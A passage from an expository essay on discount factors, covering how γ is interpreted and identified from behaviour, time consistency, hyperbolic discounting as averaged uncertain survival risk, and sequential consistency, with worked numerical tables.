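| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 0.90 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 still cares about rewards more than ten steps away, which account for about a third of the value of a constant reward stream. It would give up a reward of 5 now for a reward of 1,000 fifty steps away, which is worth 5.15 now.

When γ is near 1, a small change in it can greatly change the value of future rewards. As Pitis points out, moving from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a perpetual reward by over 10 per cent, from 100 to about 111. An equal increase from 0.900 to 0.901 raises it by only 1 per cent. Few people could say whether their factor is 0.990 or 0.991, so asking them for it is a poor way to learn how much they care about the future. Pitis suggests asking instead about the long-run quantities that the factors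 produce, such as the discounted number of future visits to each state. The value of a plan is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward in that state, so an error of 1 per cent in all of them changes the value by only 1 per cent.

We also need to know how long a step lasts to interpret a discount factor. A factor of 0.99 per day is equivalent to 0.9996 per hour, 0.93 per week or 0.026 per year, all with a half-life of 69 days. An agent with these preferences values a reward a year away at less than 3 per cent of its immediate value, although a daily factor of 0.99 sounds patient. A robot that acts ten times a second with a factor of 0.99 has a half-life of 6.9 seconds. If an engineer makes it act twenty times a second without changing γ, the half-life falls to about 3.4 seconds. To preserve the robot's preferences, the engineer must replace γ by its square root, about 0.995,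 and divide each reward between the two shorter steps.

γ(t) may differ between events simply because some events last longer than others. Someone who discounts by a constant factor of 0.9 per hour has a factor of 0.9 for an hour in a waiting room and 0.729 for a three-hour film. An experimenter could check for this by comparing events of equal length.

### A taste for earlier rewards or a fear of stopping

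Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all, but after each event there is a chance of 1 − γ that no more rewards arrive. It receives the first reward for certain, the second with probability γ and the third with probability γ², so its expected total is the discounted return. With γ = 0.9 and three rewards of 1, the agent has a 0.1 chance of receiving 1, a 0.09 chance of receiving 2 and a 0.81 chance of receiving 3. The expected total is 0.1 + 0.18 + 2.43 = 2.71, the same as the discounted return of three certain rewards.

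An agent that discounts by 0.9 and expects to go on forever therefore ranks all plans the same way as an agent that doesn't discount but expects to last ten steps on average. The 0.9 is the first agent's preference for earlier reward and the second agent's belief about its chance of surviving each step. A discount factor can also combine the two. If a person's choices fit a factor of 0.855, they may discount by 0.9 and expect to survive each step with probability 0.95, or discount by 0.95 and expect to survive with probability 0.9.

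In the theorems about lotteries, γ can only reflect the agent's taste, because the agent compares t·A with t·B on the stipulation that A or B will follow t. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the termination probabilities of a decision process play no part in their utility theorem, where the process matters only because it determines which histories are possible. But a person in an experiment may not believe the stipulation. If offered a prize to be paid next year, they may doubt that they will be alive to collect it or that the experimenter will be around to pay.

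One way to tell whether an agent discounts from taste or from belief is to guarantee, in a way the agent finds credible, that the process will continue. In the choice about which prospect to delay, an agent that only feared stopping would then be indifferent at even odds. An agent with a taste for earlier rewards and a factor of 0.9 would still need a probability of 0.526. That is close to 0.5, so a longer delay would make the two agents easier to tell apart. After ten steps the factor is 0.35, and the break-even probability is 0.74.

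Another test is to change the risk. Suppose a new treatment raises a patient's chance of surviving each year from 0.9 to 0.95. If the patient's discount factor was 0.9 only because of the risk, the factor should rise to 0.95. If the patient already expected to survive and cared less about later years, it should stay at 0.9. We can also look at rewards that don't depend on the agent's survival. Someone who discounts their own holidays but not a donation to a hospital is probably worried that they won't live to take the holidays.

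The equivalence between discounting and stopping also fails for agents that dislike risk in the total, as people may well do. Suppose an agent ranks gambles by the expected square root of the total, and must choose between a single reward of 2.7 now and a reward of 1 at each of three steps. If it discounts by 0.9 and has no chance of stopping, the three rewards add up to 2.71, so it prefers them. If it doesn't discount but has a 0.1 chance of stopping after each step, the expected square root of their total is 1.630, below the single reward's 1.643, so it prefers the single reward.

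*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) addresses the more general problem of separating what people want from what they expect. In one example, a person compares two short clips of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. Each step gives a reward of −1. The robot takes a single step to the left in one clip and two steps in the other. The person may prefer the single step because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. An observer who knows this is false, and assumes the person knows it too, would conclude that the person likes the left side of the grid.

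Marklund and Van Roy avoid this mistake by scoring each clip as the sum of its rewards plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. They prove that, under two axioms, the inferred rewards correctly rank endless futures even if the estimate is wrong. Clips could also help us learn where a discount factor comes from, though the theorem doesn't address this because it concerns people who care about the long run, with γ approaching 1. A person who discounts only for fear of stopping should count every reward in a clip in full, because the clip shows the robot receiving it. This person would value two rewards of 1 at 2, while someone who prefers earlier rewards and has a factor of 0.9 would value them at 1.9.

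All of this assumes that the agent knows the risk and that the risk is constant. An agent that is unsure of the level of risk need not discount exponentially.

### When any factor will do

Even if we set beliefs aside, an agent's preferences may not determine γ. Suppose someone chooses only between single sums of money at known dates, such as 100 now or 110 next year. *Time Preference* (Fishburn and Rubinstein, 1982) gives axioms for such choices, and *Choice Over Time* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) restates them for gains. The person's ranking of dated sums must be complete and transitive. More money is better at any date, and a positive sum is better if it comes sooner. Small changes in the sum or the date don't cause jumps in the ranking. Under stationarity, if the person is indifferent between two dated sums, they remain indifferent when both dates move by the same amount.

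If these conditions hold, the person ranks a sum x received at date t by γᵗu(x). Surprisingly, by the theorem, such a function u exists for *any* γ between 0 and 1, so we can pick the discount factor first and adjust the utility function to suit it.

Suppose a person ranks dated sums by 0.9ᵗx. These values are all positive, so squaring them doesn't change their order. The same ranking is therefore given by 0.81ᵗx², which has a discount factor of 0.81 and a utility function of x². Other exponents give other factors. For example, an exponent of ln 0.99 / ln 0.9, about 0.095, gives a factor of 0.99.

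| Option | γ = 0.9, u = x | γ = 0.81, u = x² | γ = 0.99, u = x^0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 in two years | 105.3 | 11,088 | 1.559 |
| 100 now | 100 | 10,000 | 1.552 |
| 110 in one year | 99 | 9,801 | 1.550 |

The order is the same in every column, and would be the same for any other dated sums. Manzini and Mariotti observe that we don't even need a discount factor. Taking logarithms and rescaling turns the ranking into v(x) − t, where each year of waiting subtracts a fixed amount instead of multiplying the value by a factor.

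These preferences determine how much extra money makes up for a delay. The person in the table always wants about 11 per cent more for each year of waiting. But the preferences don't determine how much of that 11 per cent comes from impatience and how much from the shape of the utility function. As Manzini and Mariotti put it, we would need another way to find u before we could treat γ as a measure of impatience.

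Benoît and Ok (2007), in *Delay aversion*, show that a bargaining result economists had attributed to aversion to risk is about aversion to delay. In a common model of bargaining, two people take turns to make offers until one accepts, and each receives a single payment. Alvin Roth proved in 1985 that a bargainer's share falls if their utility function becomes more concave (flatter at high sums), and he concluded that aversion to risk harms a bargainer, although the model contains no risk. Benoît and Ok's reading is plausible because squaring discounted utility preserves the ranking of dated payments, so a bargainer with a discount factor of 0.9 and a utility of √x ranks them exactly as one with a factor of 0.81 and a utility of x.

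### How sums and gambles determine the factor

The freedom to change the discount factor and u together disappears when one option can contain several rewards. Suppose the choice is between 100 now and two payments of 60, one now and one next year. With a factor of 0.9 and u = x, the two payments are worth 60 + 54 = 114, which is more than 100. With a factor of 0.81 and u = x², they are worth 3,600 + 2,916 = 6,516, which is less than the 10,000 for 100 now. Squaring each term doesn't square the sum, so the two formulas rank the options differently, and the agent's choice between these options can distinguish them.

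Gambles have the same effect. Compare 100 now with a fair coin toss that pays 190 next year or nothing. On the first formula, the toss is worth 0.5 × 171 = 85.5, so the person takes the 100. On the second, the toss is worth 0.5 × 0.81 × 36,100 = 14,621 and 100 now is worth 10,000, so the person takes the toss. The uniqueness of utility rules out nonlinear rescaling in both cases because the ranking depends on a sum or an average.

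Ok and Masatlioglu (2003), in *A General Theory of Time Preferences*, therefore distinguish between the two kinds of theory. Preferences over dated prizes suit problems such as bargaining or deciding when to cut down a tree. Analyzing saving and investment requires preferences over whole streams of consumption, which Koopmans studied.

In some reinforcement learning tasks, an agent's behaviour depends on its discount factor γ, and in others it doesn't. Suppose a program receives a single reward of 1 for leaving a maze. If chance plays no part, it will take the shortest route whatever its γ, so we can't infer γ from its behaviour. Now suppose it can either leave safely in ten steps or try a passage that takes five steps but has a 0.3 chance of trapping it forever. With γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.35 and the passage 0.41, so the program tries the passage. With γ = 0.99, they are worth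 0.90 and 0.67, so it takes the safe route.

Even a discount factor that preferences determine uniquely can mislead us when we compare two people. Benoît and Ok consider two people who must decide how to spend a fixed sum over an endless future. Suppose the sum is £100 and earns no interest. The first person has a factor of 0.95 and a utility of x, and the second has a factor of 0.9 and a utility of √x. The first person spends everything at once, because each pound adds the same amount to utility and that utility is discounted if it comes later. The second spends £19 in the first period, about £15.40 in the second and £12.50 in the third. An observer would call the first person more impatient, although their discount factor is higher.

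Benoît and Ok therefore define aversion to delay without mentioning γ. Person A is more averse to delay than person B if A prefers an increase in consumption at an earlier date to an increase at a later one whenever B does. Under exponential discounting, A's discount factor then can't be higher than B's, but a lower factor alone doesn't make A more averse to delay. The factor measures how much less a unit of *utility* counts when it comes later. To predict how someone will spend money, we also need to know how much utility they get from different amounts of it.

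### The same best policy at every factor

Suppose we watch an agent that always does what is best by its own lights. We might expect its behaviour to reveal its discount factor, but Pitis proves that it doesn't. Let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, and let U*(s) be the utility of acting as well as possible from the start. Choose any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and define the reward

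R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. Moving the last term to the other side gives

U*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[U*(s′)]

This is the equation that the best attainable values satisfy in a Markov decision process with reward R and factor γ. Every action therefore has the same value in the new process as before, and the same policy is best. Pitis calls this process the optimizing MDP and shows that, for each γ, only one reward function preserves these values.

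We can try this on the Cliff Example, where the best plan is worth 70 from the high path, 80 from the middle path and 100 from the low path. Pausing for one step before jumping lowers a plan's value by 10 on either upper path. These are the rewards for three choices of γ.

| Event | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step along the high path | 60 | 25 | −3 |
| Step along the middle path | 70 | 30 | −2 |
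| Step along the low path | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Jump from high to middle | 70 | 30 | −2 |
| Jump from middle to low | 80 | 30 | −10 |

In every column, the agent jumps down as soon as it can. This behaviour is consistent with the agent being completely short-sighted (γ = 0) and liking jumps, but also with it being far-sighted (γ = 0.9) and accepting two unpleasant jumps to reach the low path.

Choices between inferior plans can distinguish the columns. Consider jumping at once from the high path, waiting one step first, and waiting two steps first. The first two plans are worth 70 and 60 in every column. The third is worth 60 when γ is 0, 55 when it is 0.5 and 51 when it is 0.9. Waiting once is worth 10 less than jumping at once, and waiting twice is worth a further 0, 5 or 9 less. Dividing the second difference by the first gives γ. We could find out which γ is right by asking the agent for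 break-even odds. But an agent that always jumps at once never has to decide whether waiting once is better than waiting twice.

Pitis argues that misvaluing inferior plans can matter even when the best plan is right, because an agent may never find the best plan. He notes that people, the only general-purpose agents we know, often fall short of it. He gives an equation that relates a plan's true utility to its value in the optimizing MDP, but the equation doesn't ensure that better plans have higher values. With γ = 0.9, walking the high path forever and walking the middle path forever each have a value 100 below that of the best plan from the same place, but their true utilities fall short by 20 and 80 respectively.

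Changing the environment can also lead an agent with these rewards to choose an inferior plan. Suppose someone builds a fence between the middle path and the low path. In the original example, staying on the high path has utility 50, and jumping down to walk along the middle path forever has utility −2, so an agent on the high path should now stay there. An agent with any of the three sets of rewards in the table would jump. With γ = 0.9, for example, it would value staying at −30 and jumping at −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20. The rewards that reproduced the right behaviour on the open cliff no longer do so once the fence is built. This can happen because the formula for R uses U*, which depends on where actions lead, so the rewards incorporate facts about the environment that may change.

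### Estimating the factor from behaviour

People don't always choose the best option, and we can learn more about their preferences from their mistakes than from perfect behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists independently developed closely related models for inferring preferences from such choices. In these models, an agent is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. In the simplest version, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over another equals the difference in their values.

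Suppose a student works on 73 per cent of evenings and rests on the others. The odds of working are about 2.7 to 1, and their logarithm is 1, so working is worth 1 more than resting. An observer could suppose that the student doesn't care about tomorrow and enjoys working more than resting by 1. Or the student could have a discount factor of 0.9 and dislike working by 0.8, but expect it to make tomorrow better by 2, since −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, even though we now see how often the student chooses each option.

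In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) report that for any factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some set of utilities reproduces all the choices in the data. Economists often respond by assuming a plausible value such as 0.95, but their data can't show that this value is wrong.

To learn γ, we need something that changes the future without changing how much the agent enjoys the present. If a new scholarship doubles the benefit of working from 2 to 4, the student who doesn't care about tomorrow will still work 73 per cent of evenings, while the student with a factor of 0.9 will value working at −0.8 + 3.6 = 2.8 more than resting and will work 94 per cent of them. Economists call the assumption that the scholarship doesn't affect tonight's enjoyment an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord list studies that rely on such assumptions.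 In one of them, Chevalier and Goolsbee assumed that a textbook's expected resale price doesn't affect how much a student values using it now. If students respond to an extra 20 in resale value next year as they would to a discount of 18 today, their factor is 0.9.

Abbring and Daljord prove that one exclusion restriction generally narrows γ down only to a finite set of values, once we exclude values close to 1, although many economists thought it was enough to determine γ. More than one value can remain because different discount factors can produce the same response. Suppose a change makes an option better by 10 next year and worse by 10 the year after. Its effect on the option's value is 10γ − 10γ², which is 1.6 both when γ is 0.2 (2 − 0.4) and when γ is 0.8 (8 − 6.4). A second restriction can determine which value is right. If a change that only adds 10 next year raises the option's value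 by 8, γ must be 0.8.

The restrictions also make the model testable. If no single discount factor satisfies two of them, the data on choices contradict the model.

Another way to determine γ is to assume that the utility function has a particular form. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models of competing firms, includes a result of this kind, in which the data generally determine both γ and the parameters of the payoffs. Such results also depend on assumptions about the random part of people's choices. Abbring and Daljord describe work by Norets and Tang, who allowed this part to follow an unknown distribution. A range of discount factors then fits the data, and if we assume almost nothing about the distribution, every factor between 0 and 1 fits.

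More complicated discounting needs more evidence. Some people seem to apply an extra penalty to everything after the present, on top of a constant discount factor. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) extends the method to this case, which has two unknown numbers and requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

Computer scientists usually want to infer the rewards and assume they know γ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) treats discounting as part of a behavioural model, a rule that determines which policy an agent with given rewards will follow. The remaining ambiguity is the set of rewards that lead to the same policy under that rule. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that we can recover the rewards,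 up to a constant, if we see the same agent act under two different known discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Their agents receive a bonus for randomising, so they sometimes take inferior actions. We can change a program's discount factor but not a person's, so for people we can look for a change of environment instead, like the fence on the cliff.

None of these methods separates taste from belief on its own. Abbring and Daljord assume that people's expectations are correct, and estimate the discount factor from how strongly people respond to what will happen. If the student doesn't discount at all but thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the scholarship will never be paid, and the economist leaves this out, the student will appear to have a factor of 0.9.

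### Factors that make computation easier

When the agent is a program, we can read γ in its code, but we can't infer from it what the designer wants, because designers also choose γ to make a problem easier to solve.

Rawat and Rust explain why a lower factor helps. A standard method starts with a guess about the value of each state and repeatedly replaces it with the best immediate reward plus γ times the value of what follows. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ. Reducing this error to a thousandth of its original size takes 66 rounds when γ is 0.9, 688 when it is 0.99 and 6,905 when it is 0.999. Another method, policy iteration, needs only a few rounds even when γ is near 1, but each round requires solving a system of equations with one unknown per state, which is slow when there are many states.

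For problems with continuous quantities, such as a robot's position and speed, no algorithm can escape the cost entirely. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that the number of operations in the worst case grows at least as fast as

1/[(1 − γ)ε]^(2d + c)

where ε is the error we will accept, d is the number of continuous quantities that describe the state and c is the number that describe the action. With two for the state and one for the action, the exponent is 5. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 then makes this bound 100,000 times larger.

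A high factor also makes mistakes harder to detect. A program can check its estimates by seeing how far they change in one more round. If they change by at most 0.1, the estimates may be off from the true values by as much as 1 when γ is 0.9, and by as much as 10 when γ is 0.99. These errors can lead the program to the wrong action if they differ between states, but adding the same number to the value of every state doesn't affect which action looks best.

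A designer may therefore want one factor and use another, as White did with the simulated taxi. We can calculate what is lost by using the wrong factor only if we keep the two numbers apart. Suppose a designer wants a factor of 0.999, but the program plans with 0.99 because it then needs about a tenth as many rounds. The program can choose a reward of 1 now or 2 after 200 steps. The later reward is worth 1.64 by the designer's standard but only 0.27 when discounted at 0.99, so the program takes the 1. The 0.99 is only a way to save time if the designer would switch to 0.999 on a faster computer, but it is part of what they want if they would keep it however fast the computer was.

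## Must a consistent agent discount exponentially?

An agent with a constant discount factor never abandons a plan just because time has passed. If it prefers a reward of 110 on day 101 to 100 on day 100, it will still prefer the 110 when day 100 arrives. Economists call this property time consistency. *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2014) repeats the common claim that only exponential discounting is time consistent. This claim depends on the assumption that the agent's attitude to delay never changes as it gets older. If the claim holds, anyone who thinks that a rational agent should keep to its plans has a strong argument for a constant factor.

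### A preference that reverses

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward n days away a weight such as 1/(1+n). The table shows how an agent with these weights values the two payments as they get closer.

| Day of choice | 100 on day 100 | 110 on day 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 2.12 |
| 91 | 10 | 10 |
| 95 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 55 |

The agent plans to wait for the 110, becomes indifferent on day 91 and takes the 100 on day 100. It changes its mind because waiting one extra day halves a reward's weight if the wait starts now, but reduces it by only about 1 per cent if it starts in 100 days. Many people seem to choose like this. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites an experiment in which people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but preferred $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

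Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on how far away a reward is, every pattern except the exponential one leads to such reversals. Let D(n) be the weight of a reward n days away. An agent choosing between a reward n days away and another one day later will wait if D(n+1)/D(n) exceeds the earlier reward divided by the later one, which is 100/110, or about 0.91, in the example. With hyperbolic weights, D(n+1)/D(n) is about 0.99 at a distance of 100 days and 0.5 at a distance of 0, so the agent at first prefers to wait but takes the earlier reward when the day comes. Whenever the ratio differs between two distances, we can find a pair of rewards that the agent ranks differently at each. To rule out every reversal, the ratio must be the same number γ at every distance, so D(n) = γⁿ.

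### Exploitation and foresight

A trader can make money from the agent in the table. Suppose the agent owns a claim to 100 on day 100. On day 0, the trader offers to exchange it for a claim to 110 on day 101, for a fee of 0.05 payable at once. The agent accepts because the exchange is worth 0.09 to it. On day 100, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for a fee of 40. The agent accepts again because it would have 60 today after the fee, and it values 110 tomorrow at only 55. It now has the claim it started with and has paid 40.05 in fees.

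The trader can exploit the agent only if the agent fails to predict its own behaviour. If the agent knows on day 0 that it will reverse the exchange, it can see that the first trade would leave it with 60 on day 100 instead of 100, so it will refuse. But it still won't get the 110 that it prefers on day 0 unless it binds itself in advance, and on day 0 it would pay up to 0.09 to do so.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of planning around a reversal. At step 1, an agent weights the rewards of the first three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it will weight the second and third rewards by 3 and 1. It can take a reward of 4 immediately and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

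| Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value of the remainder at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind will aim for 9 and end up with 5. One that foresees it will take the 4 immediately, which is worth 8, but would get 9 if it could bind itself.

In effect, the second agent treats its future selves as other players in a game and looks for a plan that no single self would want to depart from, called a subgame perfect equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the distant future matters little enough. But there may be several. Suppose an agent weights this step's reward and the next step's equally and ignores all later rewards. It can take a single reward at any step, worth 1/2 at the first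 step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. Without foresight, it always plans to take the reward at the next step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. (An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 takes the 3/4 at the third step.) With foresight, it should take the reward now if its next self would wait, and wait if its next self would take it. It can therefore plan to take the reward at the first odd step it reaches or at the first even one, and no self has a reason to deviate from either plan. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights.

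Small inconsistencies in discounting do little harm. Judged by the agent's discount weights at the first step, its loss is limited by the total change in those weights over time, so a program whose exponential weights contain rounding errors won't behave much worse. The exploitation argument therefore counts against agents that fail to foresee large reversals in their preferences. It doesn't show that hyperbolic weights are irrational in an agent that knows it has them.

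### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Strotz's result assumes that the weights depend only on distance in time. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) clarifies the role of this assumption by separating three conditions on how someone ranks dated payments.

*Stationarity*, which Koopmans imposed on whole consumption programmes, concerns choices made on a single day. It requires that an agent who is indifferent between two dated payments remain indifferent when both are moved by the same number of days.

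Preferences are *time invariant* if they stay the same when the choice and the payments are all delayed by the same amount of time. Someone with such preferences who is indifferent today between 100 now and 110 in a week will also be indifferent next month between 100 then and 110 a week later.

An agent is *time consistent* if its preferences between the same dated payments don't change as time passes. For example, a time-consistent agent who is indifferent today between 100 on 1 June and 110 on 8 June will still be indifferent when 1 June comes.

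Any two of these conditions imply the third. For example, suppose time invariance and time consistency hold, and on day 0 someone is indifferent between one payment on day 5 and another on day 8. By time invariance, on day 100 they will be indifferent between the same payments on days 105 and 108. By time consistency, on day 0 they are already indifferent between those later payments. Delaying both payments by 100 days therefore doesn't change their indifference on day 0, as stationarity requires.

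No single condition implies another, as the table shows. It gives the weight that an agent on day k assigns to a reward on day t.

| Weight on day k of a reward on day t | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9^(t−k) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1/(1+t−k) | No | Yes | No |
| 1/(1+t) | No | No | Yes |
| 0.5^(t−k) on weekdays, 0.9^(t−k) at weekends | Yes | No | No |

So a consistent agent must be stationary only if it is also time invariant, and reason may not require time invariance. Someone with a birthday on day 10 may prefer one bottle of wine on day 10 to two on day 11, but prefer two on day 12 to one on day 11. This violates stationarity, yet the person can be time consistent by keeping the same preferences every day until the birthday. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses a similar wine example and concludes that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but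 stationarity has none. A defender of stationarity could reply that birthday wine is a different good, like the concert heard with a hangover, but this doesn't show that an agent's impatience must stay the same throughout its life.

Halevy tested all three conditions on 117 first-year students in Vancouver. They chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and between the same sums in four and five weeks. Four weeks later, when the earlier payment had become immediate, they made the second choice again.

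| Conditions satisfied | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
| Time consistency only | 15 |
| Stationarity only | 25 |
| Time invariance only | 12 |
| None | 24 |

Hyperbolic discounting predicts that people will be time invariant and will demand more for a wait that starts immediately than for one that starts later. Only 3 of the 117 students fitted this description. An experimenter who asked questions only on the first day would have wrongly classed the 15 students in the second row as likely to change their plans. The experimenter would also have missed the inconsistency of the 25 students in the third row.

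The classification is sensitive to small errors, because a student whose answers differed by $1 counts as violating a condition. If we ignore such differences, 56 students satisfy all three conditions and about 60 per cent are consistent. The sums were small and the delays short, so a shortage of cash could make someone impatient one month and patient the next. Halevy found that about a third of the students whose preferences varied over time had at least once chosen every immediate payment on offer. The results therefore don't rule out hyperbolic discounting in general, but they show that inconsistency often has other causes.

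### Discounting by calendar date

The third agent in the table of weights is consistent because its weights depend on the date of the reward, not on how far away it is. On day 100, it gives the payments on days 100 and 101 weights of 1/101 and 1/102, just as it did on day 0. Multiplying both weights by 101 doesn't change any choice. The payment of 100 is then worth 100 and the payment of 110 is worth 108.9, so the agent still prefers to wait.

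Lattimore and Hutter prove that every consistent agent works in this way. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. It is consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t)

for every t from k onwards. To see why, consider a choice between one reward at time t₁ and another at time t₂. Only the ratio of the two weights matters. If this ratio changed between time 1 and time k, we could choose two rewards that the agent would rank one way at first and the other way later. The ratio must therefore stay the same for every pair of dates, so the whole list of weights can change only by a common multiple. The list itself can follow any pattern, as long as the agent keeps it.

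The framework of al-Nowaihi and Dhami also allows this, despite their claim that only exponential discounting is consistent. They call a discount function additive if discounting a reward from day t to day r gives the same result in one stage as in two. They prove that a discount function is additive exactly when it has the form φ(t)/φ(r) for some function φ. The hyperbolic weight (1+r)/(1+t) has this form. An agent that always discounts back to the current day r with this weight behaves exactly like the agent that discounts by calendar date.

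Another consistent agent counts every reward equally up to a fixed date and ignores later ones. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses such a fixed lifetime instead of discounting to keep the total reward finite. A horizon that moves forward with the agent doesn't guarantee consistency. The agent that waited forever for a better reward also counted rewards equally, but only within a two-step window that moved forward with it.

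If an agent discounts by calendar date, its patience rises or falls as time passes. With a weight of 1/(1+t) on day t, the discount factor for the next day is 0.5 on day 0, 0.67 on day 1 and 0.99 on day 100. Lattimore and Hutter consider this realistic because people tend to become less short-sighted as they age.

### Sequential Consistency

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues uses a single ranking of lotteries over whole histories, so it has no separate ranking for each day that could conflict with the others. In an appendix, they describe the passage of time as the beginning of a history becoming certain, and propose a condition called Sequential Consistency. Suppose C is a lottery that may begin with history h. Let C[h→A] be the lottery we get by replacing whatever follows h in C with A. The condition requires that

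h·A ≻ h·B exactly when C[h→A] ≻ C[h→B]

where ≻ means "is strictly preferred to". On the left, h is certain. On the right, h is only one of the things that might happen. An agent that satisfies this condition makes the same plan for what to do after h as it would choose once h had happened.

Independence implies this condition. Suppose C begins with h with probability p, and let D be the lottery over everything else that C might lead to. The comparison on the right is then between p(h·A) + (1−p)D and p(h·B) + (1−p)D. Independence requires the agent to rank these as it ranks h·A and h·B. We should read the condition as applying only when p is above 0, because otherwise the two lotteries on the right are identical.

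Bowling and colleagues think that someone may reject independence but will find it much harder to reject Sequential Consistency. Maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity within a limit is a kind of goal that violates both. Suppose a delivery robot must keep its expected damage to at most 1. It has a 0.5 chance of meeting a traffic jam, and otherwise it does no damage. In a jam, it can take a shortcut, which earns 10 and causes an expected damage of 2, or wait, which earns 5 and causes none. Before setting out, it plans to take the shortcut, because the expected damage is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is within the limit. Once it is in the jam, the shortcut's expected damage is 2, so the robot changes its plan and waits, even though it does not discount at all.

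Sequential Consistency doesn't imply exponential discounting, or even temporal γ-indifference. Suppose an agent gives a reward with n events before it a weight of 1/(1+n) and ranks lotteries by their expected total weighted reward. It satisfies the four axioms of expected utility, so it satisfies Sequential Consistency and never changes its plans. It prefers 100 now to 110 after one neutral event, because the weighted values are 100 and 55. But if a hundred neutral events come before both, it prefers the 110, because the weighted values are then 0.99 and 1.08. This violates memorylessness, and therefore temporal γ-indifference with any positive factor.

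The timing axiom thus requires an agent to keep to its plan and also to rank its possible futures as it would if its history were just beginning. This second requirement is close to time invariance. Bowling and colleagues say that their paper doesn't address hyperbolic discounting.

### An unknown risk of stopping

An agent that discounts by calendar date needs a reason to treat one date as special. Peter Sozou described one in 1998. If an agent doesn't know how likely it is to survive, the special date may be the day it started to learn.

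An agent with no pure time preference that faces a known, constant risk of stopping chooses as if it discounted exponentially. At a rate of λ per day, its chance of surviving n days is e^(−λn). Suppose instead that it doesn't know λ and considers low rates more likely than high ones, with the probability density

(1/k)e^(−λ/k)

where k is the average rate it expects. To find its overall chance of surviving n days, we average e^(−λn) over all possible rates:

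∫₀^∞ e^(−λn) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(n + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kn)

With k = 1, this gives the weights 1/(1+n). Each possible rate leads to exponential discounting, but the average of these exponential discount functions is hyperbolic. A high rate makes the agent unlikely to survive a few days, so it contributes almost nothing to the chance of surviving a hundred days. The weight on distant rewards therefore comes almost entirely from the low rates, under which one more day adds little risk.

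On day 0, this agent prefers 110 on day 101 to 100 on day 100, but it also prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow. It looks as though it will change its mind on day 100. But if it reaches day 100, it will have learned something about the risk. High rates are now much less plausible, because the agent would probably not have survived them. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the original density by e^(−λs), the chance of surviving the s days that have passed. The result is another exponential density, with an average rate of k/(1 + ks). The chance of surviving a further n days is then

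1/(1 + kn/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + n))

With k = 1, s = 100 and n = 1, this is 101/102, or 0.99. The agent values the 110 at 108.9 and waits for it, as planned. The formula is the same as for the agent that discounts by calendar date, but this agent grows more patient because its estimate of the risk falls, from 1 per day on day 0 to 1/101 per day on day 100.

The exact hyperbola depends on the density we chose, but the one-day factor rises with distance whenever the agent considers more than one rate possible. Halevy offers this kind of explanation for some of the 15 students who were consistent but not stationary. A student who distrusts the experimenter at first may want the money immediately, but be happy to wait an extra week once the experimenter has turned up with the money four weeks later.

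This explanation doesn't cover everyone who seems to discount hyperbolically. Someone who planned to wait and then takes the 100 on day 100 has either ignored the evidence of their survival or has some other reason to be impatient. We also need to check that the choices on different days concern the same risk. A lender who meets a new borrower every month has to start learning again with each one, and may always be impatient about new loans without ever changing their mind about an old one.

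### Averaging different discount factors

The same pattern can arise without risk. Suppose a planner counts two people equally, and their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. For a reward that both value equally, the planner's weight at each delay is the average of their weights at that delay.

| Steps away | 0.5ⁿ | 0.9ⁿ | Average | Ratio to the average one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
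| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.656 | 0.359 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 0.175 | 0.90 |

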